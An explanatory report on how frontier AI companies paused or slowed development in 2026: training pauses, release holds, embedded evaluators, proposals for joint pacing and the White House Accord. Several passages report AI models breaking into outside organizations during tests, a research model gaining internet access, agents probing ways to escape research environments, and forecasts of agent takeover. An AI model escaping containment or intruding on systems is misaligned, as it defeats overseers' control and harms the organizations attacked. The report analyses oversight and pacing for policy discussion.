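The table lists the main cases of 2026, including one that began before the attack. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The details of Anthropic's summer halt come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), those of Meta's delay from ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), and those of the end of OpenAI's hold on its largest run from its *Path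 to Astra* (September 2026).

| Company and date | What stopped | What went on | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | General release of Claude Mythos | Use by cybersecurity companies from April | About four months | That the public couldn't use it, but not when it was ready |
| OpenAI, August | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Two weeks | Only OpenAI's statements |
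| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Until August 28 | Only OpenAI's statements |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and training in higher-risk RL environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks | Outside testers would know if their own work had stopped |
| Meta, by mid-September | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Only Meta's statements |
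| OpenAI, September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Security tests and product launches | 11 days | Only OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI, September 28 | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models | OpenAI shelved the release | That the model did not come out |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Only Anthropic's statements |

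### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI said in early August that it was pausing some work. On August 18 it disclosed that it had stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it did smaller-scale work, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research projects involving cyberattacks or Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

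The attack on Hugging Face was probably not the only reason. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack.

Those safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, and RL training requires a lot of it because the model has to attempt each task. If a training run consisted entirely of monitored inference and OpenAI gave it no extra chips, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks, a delay as long as the pause. The real delay is smaller, since only part of a run is inference and OpenAI can add chips, but it recurs with every run. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause any activity that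 the monitors flag unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It restarted 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the flaws they found.

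OpenAI unveiled a new model, GPT-6 Sol, two days into the pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Customers would therefore hardly have noticed the pause.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have decided for itself that its defenses were good enough to resume training.

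OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its researchers raised safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October but released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 instead. Customers waited between 17 days and nearly seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The decision probably cost OpenAI some sales, but it may not have slowed the development of GPT-6.2.

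OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On another occasion, OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use and later restored limited access, IT Brief UK reported.

### Anthropic and Meta before November

Anthropic's longest delay began months before the attack on Hugging Face. From February to June, it held Claude Mythos back from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, it gave cybersecurity companies access so they could start repairing critical software, as thezvi described in *AI #163*. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

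Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. But the delay was useful even if no rival waited, because software companies could fix flaws before other developers had models that could find them. A company that unilaterally postpones training gets no such benefit if its rivals soon build the same capabilities.

By the end of August, Anthropic had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused training in higher-risk RL environments. Its models had breached three organizations during such tests. It is hard to tell how much the training pause slowed its next model, because Anthropic continued some RL training.

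Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test. Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. The delay is some evidence that a company will hold back a model without an agreement, but nobody can tell how much Meta gave up without knowing the planned launch date.

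### Anthropic's postponed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions. According to the Associated Press, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

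Anthropic disclosed in its October 26 stock-market filing that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Tech Trenches, otherwise critical of Anthropic, believes the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

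The filing is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspected that the company had missed its schedule and presented this as restraint. Anthropic gave a security reason a month before Amodei used the delay to argue for legislation, which counts against that suspicion. But outsiders couldn't tell a deliberate delay for security from one where the company fell behind for ordinary technical reasons and used the extra time to improve security.

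The delay should also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover part of the delay, though far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. For example, researchers can use small training runs to choose better data or a better design, so the delayed large run may produce a stronger model.

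Suppose Anthropic is three months (about 13 weeks) ahead of its nearest rival. The table shows how much of that lead it would lose.

| Share of the delay recovered | Time recovered | Net loss | Share of a 13-week lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 weeks | 6 weeks | 46% |
| One third | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 31% |
| Two thirds | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 15% |

Amodei's description fits one third better than two thirds, but Anthropic is the only company in a position to know.

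A delay of a few weeks also means losing more progress than it used to. METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the central estimate, a net loss of four weeks equals about eight weeks of progress at the earlier pace.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security. Freedom Bunker reported that more than 100 others would follow, while La Nación reported that more than 100 had already moved. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2 percent of staff, though presumably a larger share of those who build models. If they stay in their new jobs, their absence could slow capabilities work well beyond January.

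Computing power matters as well as staff. Safety work received 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development during a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A later figure would help show whether the company had changed its priorities or only its schedule.

Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

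### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period for each newly trained model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company.

The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. METR estimated that around 80 percent of Anthropic's recent speedup came from its own use of AI.

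A 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back by much less than 14 days of progress, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20 percent faster, they could do in about 11.7 days what takes them 14 with the old one, so they lose about 2.3 days by waiting. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 7 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 10 to 15 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. The loss grows with the new model's effect on research speed, so the rule slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest.

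Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the distinction is not always clear. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check the 14 days, record which projects used the new model, or publish those records.

An evaluator working inside the company could check, but the public might learn little from the check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative in its November report.

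### The hold on new releases

Anthropic is also holding back new frontier releases until it improves its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. Freedom Bunker describes a pause on the general release of new frontier models, but Tech Trenches describes a hold on some newer models. The hold has no fixed end date, and Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough. Outsiders can at least see whether it releases a new model in the meantime.

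The hold came three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so the company had a new product to sell while it waited. A long hold would be more expensive. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to remain competitive.

Anthropic can hold back a model's release and still use it internally, including to help build its successor after the 14-day wait. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with internal debates said in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had shipped. If so, holding back releases could widen the gap between what the companies have and what the public can see, without slowing development much.

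### What the companies released that autumn

The table shows the main releases from September to November 2026. The first three September dates come from 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* and AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Most of the later dates come from TecAdmin (2026), which took them from the companies' announcements. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* gives the dates for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the new ChatGPT interface.

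| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | GPT-6 Astra (from the 3rd), GPT-6 Sol (22nd) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2nd) |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 (7th) | GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT (from the 7th) | Gemini 4 Argon (13th) |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17th) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10th), Hydrogen (12th), Neon (18th) |

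The three companies released seven models in ten days in November, though Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some of the autumn releases were clear improvements. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on the FrontierSWE v2 benchmark, up from 62.3 percent for Opus 5.5, which had come out less than seven weeks earlier. Chinese companies kept releasing models too, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on November 16.

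Asked about Anthropic's releases after Amodei's call to slow down, Dianne Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." This fairly describes Amodei's proposal, so a steady flow of products does not by itself show that Anthropic broke its word.

These releases are weak evidence of how fast the companies were training new models at the time. Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff (roughly when its training data ends) of June 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a cutoff of May 18, so much of the work on both models had probably begun before the attack on Hugging Face. The August and September pauses may have delayed later stages of training, but Anthropic's postponed run could not have affected any of these products.

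Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about five to six months after their knowledge cutoffs. If Anthropic's next model follows a similar schedule, customers might not notice the delay until around mid-2027.

### Whether rivals matched any pause

There is no clear case in which one company stopped work because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some RL training in the summer of 2026, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own models. Those break-ins are enough to explain why the pauses came so close together.

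Rivals also had little opportunity to match OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August after it had ended, and announced that it had restarted training in October three weeks after doing so. A rival that wanted to pause training for as long as OpenAI did would not have known when to stop or resume.

Anthropic's postponed training run gave Google and OpenAI more time. The October 26 filing disclosed the delay more than two months before January. In the five weeks between the filing and Amodei's essay, they released five new models, and neither appears to have announced a similar delay. They could have postponed a training run privately, but a secret delay would not have reassured Anthropic.

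Google took no similar action, though it seemed to face the same risks. It disclosed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that month that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", Freedom Bunker reported. Google did give cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, before making it generally available on November 10. This gave defenders some time to prepare but did not limit Google's training.

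Anthropic's investors did not seem to mind the delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that the rise may have had little to do with the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Any loss of customers to rivals would take longer than a day to appear.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI said that pausing alone in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it had paused without knowing what standards its rivals were following. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in September that the company might slow down with several others, but that some might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

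## The 2026 proposals to slow development jointly

OpenAI complained that it had paused alone. Employees and executives of the frontier companies had been discussing this problem since July, and they proposed several ways for the companies to slow down together.

### The employees' statement

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, but argued that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" if AI systems took over AI research and progress became too fast to control.

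A person could support building those tools while opposing a slowdown in 2026, which may explain why so many senior people signed. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic. Several of them lead research at their companies, which most members of the Frontier Model Forum's board do not.

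But they signed as employees, and their signatures did not commit the companies. The 76 signatories who added comments did so in a personal capacity. Some wanted more than the statement requested. Schulman hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

### Amodei's three steps

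Amodei made a more specific proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two developments had convinced him that companies needed to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

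His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
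- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, despite the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Embedded evaluators are coordination on practices. Amodei put them first because other companies would need some way to verify any later promise about pace.

He also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by testing models before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thought an agreement to substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it, would be the hardest.

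When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense. Models could not yet act coherently on their own, deceive people to any great extent or carry out significant cyberattacks, so researchers trying to fix such behavior would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 show these behaviors, so researchers can use extra time to study their causes. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

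This is a good argument about research on AI models, but governments and companies could also have used a delay in 2023 to work out how to verify a slowdown and who would enforce it. Three years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for someone to develop the tools for verification and enforcement.

The argument also depends on companies using the time for safety work. If a company postpones a large training run but its researchers spend that time making the next model more capable, the delay achieves little. Amodei acknowledged this risk when he wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

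### Who endorsed the plan and who promised anything

Other AI leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves" that day, but only Amodei and Altman made a specific promise. The table also includes Zuckerberg's position, which ETV Bharat reported a few days later.

| Leader | What he said about slowing down | What he promised |
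|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, whatever its rivals do |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI too |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right." | Nothing specific |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through". | Nothing specific |
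| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. | Nothing specific, though he cited Meta's delay of a Muse model |

Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown and xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum. But he expressed his agreement in only three words, and rivals can't tell from them what xAI will do.

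Altman said that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. On this view, safety work slows a company down, and the company can speed up again if those costs fall. Under Amodei's second step, companies would instead agree on a limit. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

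Neither Amodei nor Altman promised a particular speed that day. Their shared promise was to let outsiders in.

### The evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce assess AI models for safety problems, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to understand its behavior. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

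| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to. |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run. The monitoring study is only a preliminary agreement. |
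| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance. |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behavior | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings. |

OpenAI says that assessors can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what they need. This is considerably more access than a company gives someone testing a nearly finished model. Assessors also get more time than outsiders had after the attack on Hugging Face, when three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and, according to Mother Jones, relied heavily on AI agents to get through the material.

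The pilot is still much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the two discuss anything substantive, so an employee with a serious concern might well decide to keep quiet.

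The publication rules are better than the access rules. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect the report.

Information from employees is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that information was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been off.

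OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. That is a reasonable defense of a first trial, because outside teams need time to set up secure ways of working. However, OpenAI presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The commentator Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI might be retreating from that pledge.

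So far, OpenAI's evaluators can tell the public something about its safety practices but very little about its pace. None of the four assignments is to measure how fast OpenAI is improving its models or to check whether it has postponed a training run. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in a single run. An assessor might notice a schedule change, but other companies couldn't count on the assessor to report it.

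### METR's study of Anthropic's research speed

Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic too. His September essay had named METR as an example of a suitable organization, and METR studied Anthropic that autumn. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study began before the pledge and is separate from it. The study is still the best public evidence of what outsiders with enough access can learn about a company's pace.

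METR spent about 11 weeks on the study, from mid-August to late October. Its researchers received test scores for unreleased models, records of staffing and computing power, and internal analyses of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

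METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

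The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

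METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be exaggerating, but their estimate is compatible with a doubling of the company's overall development speed. If half the time needed to develop a model goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half to training runs that it doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

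METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. If AI soon speeds up the slower half of the work too, the overall pace could rise sharply. The report led some prominent researchers to expect this sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI #194*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario puts an intelligence explosion in 2027 and that Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks some people changed their forecasts too much because of a single report.

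In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also checked Anthropic's account of its own pace. METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the risk report had understated how much development was accelerating.

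Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. McCandlish defended the extensive redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about a roadmap is serious, because publishing the best ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But any company could cite commercial sensitivity to hide almost anything about its progress.

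METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could at least state its overall conclusions freely and disclose where the removals mattered. An agreement on pace might work similarly, with an evaluator announcing that a company had stayed within a limit without publishing the evidence. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgment and know that it had seen enough. That trust would be much harder to earn if the company could withhold data whenever it wanted.

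### From voluntary steps to legislation

On November 30, Amodei turned the September plan into an early outline for US legislation. The outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* has five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models. Anthropic had already supported such a requirement for models that companies release commercially.
2. Frontier models and companies undergo testing and auditing.
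3. Frontier companies accept embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement. They include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor.
5. Companies pace the frontier of AI more generally.

The first three principles mainly concern practices, and the last two directly concern pace. The proposed wait is the most concrete of the limits and is a longer version of the 14-day rule that Anthropic adopted for itself.

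The longer wait might have affected how Anthropic developed the models that METR studied. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, a second in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic could not have used the July model for capabilities research until at least the end of September. It would have had to develop the second model, and probably most of the third, without it. Researchers could have kept using older models, but they would have had to wait longer to use each new model's improvements in developing the next one.

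The wait also limits how many times a year this cycle can repeat. Even if a company could train a new model overnight, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year in which each model helps build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait would not limit how much each generation improves, so a company could partly compensate by making larger improvements each time.

Amodei was already saying in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Altman also welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, but he did not want OpenAI to wait for one.

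The events of the autumn strengthened the case for a law. Zuckerberg had not supported a joint slowdown, and OpenAI had given its assessors less access than Altman promised. A voluntary agreement can't bind companies that refuse to join, or force those that do join to keep generous promises. A law could cover all the frontier companies in the country and set a penalty larger than the gain from racing, which would resolve the prisoner's dilemma. It could also reduce the antitrust risk of an agreement between competitors.

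Amodei presented Anthropic's delayed training run and its 14-day rule as first steps toward following the framework voluntarily, without waiting for Congress. He repeated that he did not want to stop AI development altogether, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

### The objection that China would catch up

On the day Amodei published his September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same concerns catch up. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because if they slow down any further, "(unpaced) [Chinese Communist Party]-associated projects will pull ahead".

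That limit is a problem for Amodei's plan. In November, he put the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most in ordinary circumstances. Suppose US companies are six months ahead, both sides have been advancing at the same speed, and the US companies then halve their speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. By then, US companies have reached each level of capability up to six months later than they otherwise would have. With a 12-month lead, the delay could reach 12 months over two years. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so coordination among democracies would probably not be enough by itself.

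Several things could make the US lead over China last longer. Amodei wants the United States to keep its restrictions on exports to China while it seeks an agreement on safety. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, slower progress at US companies would slow them too. And if AI has doubled the pace of research at US companies but not in China, US companies could return to their earlier speed without losing ground. METR's study covered only Anthropic, though, so it can't show whether Chinese companies have had a similar speedup.

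The alternative is for China to slow down as well. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country with a deterrent. The comparison supports a limit that leaves both countries with powerful AI, but seeing what another country's AI companies are training is much harder than counting its missiles. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

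Wachter suggested that governments instead make AI companies more responsible for the risks they create, or limit the electricity and water available to data centers. A country could adopt either measure without waiting for companies to agree, but it would still have to worry about foreign competitors.

### The objection that leaders would protect themselves

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the US labs, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone else. He singled out Amodei's request that the government exempt their coordination from antitrust law. He argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for the most consequential technology in history.

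Amodei's own essay gives critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage makes it easier for the leaders to agree, but a company trying to catch up would fear that outcome.

The effect on competition depends on which companies have to slow down. If every developer must improve at the same limited rate, their order stays the same. If the limit applies only to frontier models, companies further behind can continue at full speed until they reach the frontier, so Cohere, for example, could gain ground on Anthropic. Smaller companies could still object to paying for the same audits as their much richer rivals, so a law would also need a threshold that exempts them.

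The move toward legislation addresses part of Gomez's objection, since elected officials would make the final rules. It doesn't address Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulations that serve its own interests. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delayed training run partly meets that challenge, because no law required the delay. But Anthropic's lead over other US companies may have made delaying easier for it than it would be for a company in third place.

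### The objection that the plan is too weak

Others doubted that the plan would change much. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that, until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, independent audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". OpenAI's November agreements support her point, because OpenAI had a say in whom some assessors could interview and what they could see. A legal right of access would answer Tabassi's objection better than another pledge. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators also supports such a right, since the supervisors who work inside banks are backed by a government agency.

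The promises about speed were weaker still. Neither Amodei nor Altman said in September how much slower their companies would go, though Amodei did say that progress would "still seem fast". A company can claim to be going "slower than it otherwise could be" at almost any speed. If Anthropic is moving at twice its pace of 2024 and early 2025 and slows by a quarter, it is still moving 50 percent faster than it was then.

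Some critics want a much stronger measure. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Amodei replies that a pause would withhold large benefits, such as treatments for disease, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build it safely if they take enough time, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. People who think the risk of losing control is already high will not be reassured, because Anthropic itself would decide when to stop.

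President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Their opposition made quick legislation less likely, and by Amodei's forecast there was little time to act. He predicted that a group of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, counting from September 2026.

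## The White House Accord and the planned standards authority

Trump and Huang both opposed a slowdown, but on September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on AI safety, with leaders of all five US frontier companies. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Three of the five companies were also planning their own standards authority, modeled on the organization that regulates US stockbrokers.

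### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which quotes much of the text, the companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
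2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

If a model in training tries to reach a server outside its test environment, the first layer should detect and block the attempt. If the monitor misses it, the internal team should find out why and repair the monitor. The outside auditor then assesses whether the repaired system works, and the board committee reads both reports. None of these four steps requires the company to tell the government, the public or its rivals, or to stop training while it makes the repair.

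The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings are the only part of the Accord that could lead to an agreement on pace, if antitrust law allows it. The four layers do not limit how fast a company trains or releases models.

The text says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies add that they are committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them.

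### How it compares with the 2023 commitments

The table compares the Accord with the White House commitments of 2023.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models | For most model-specific promises, only models more powerful than a stated frontier | Frontier models in training and in use |
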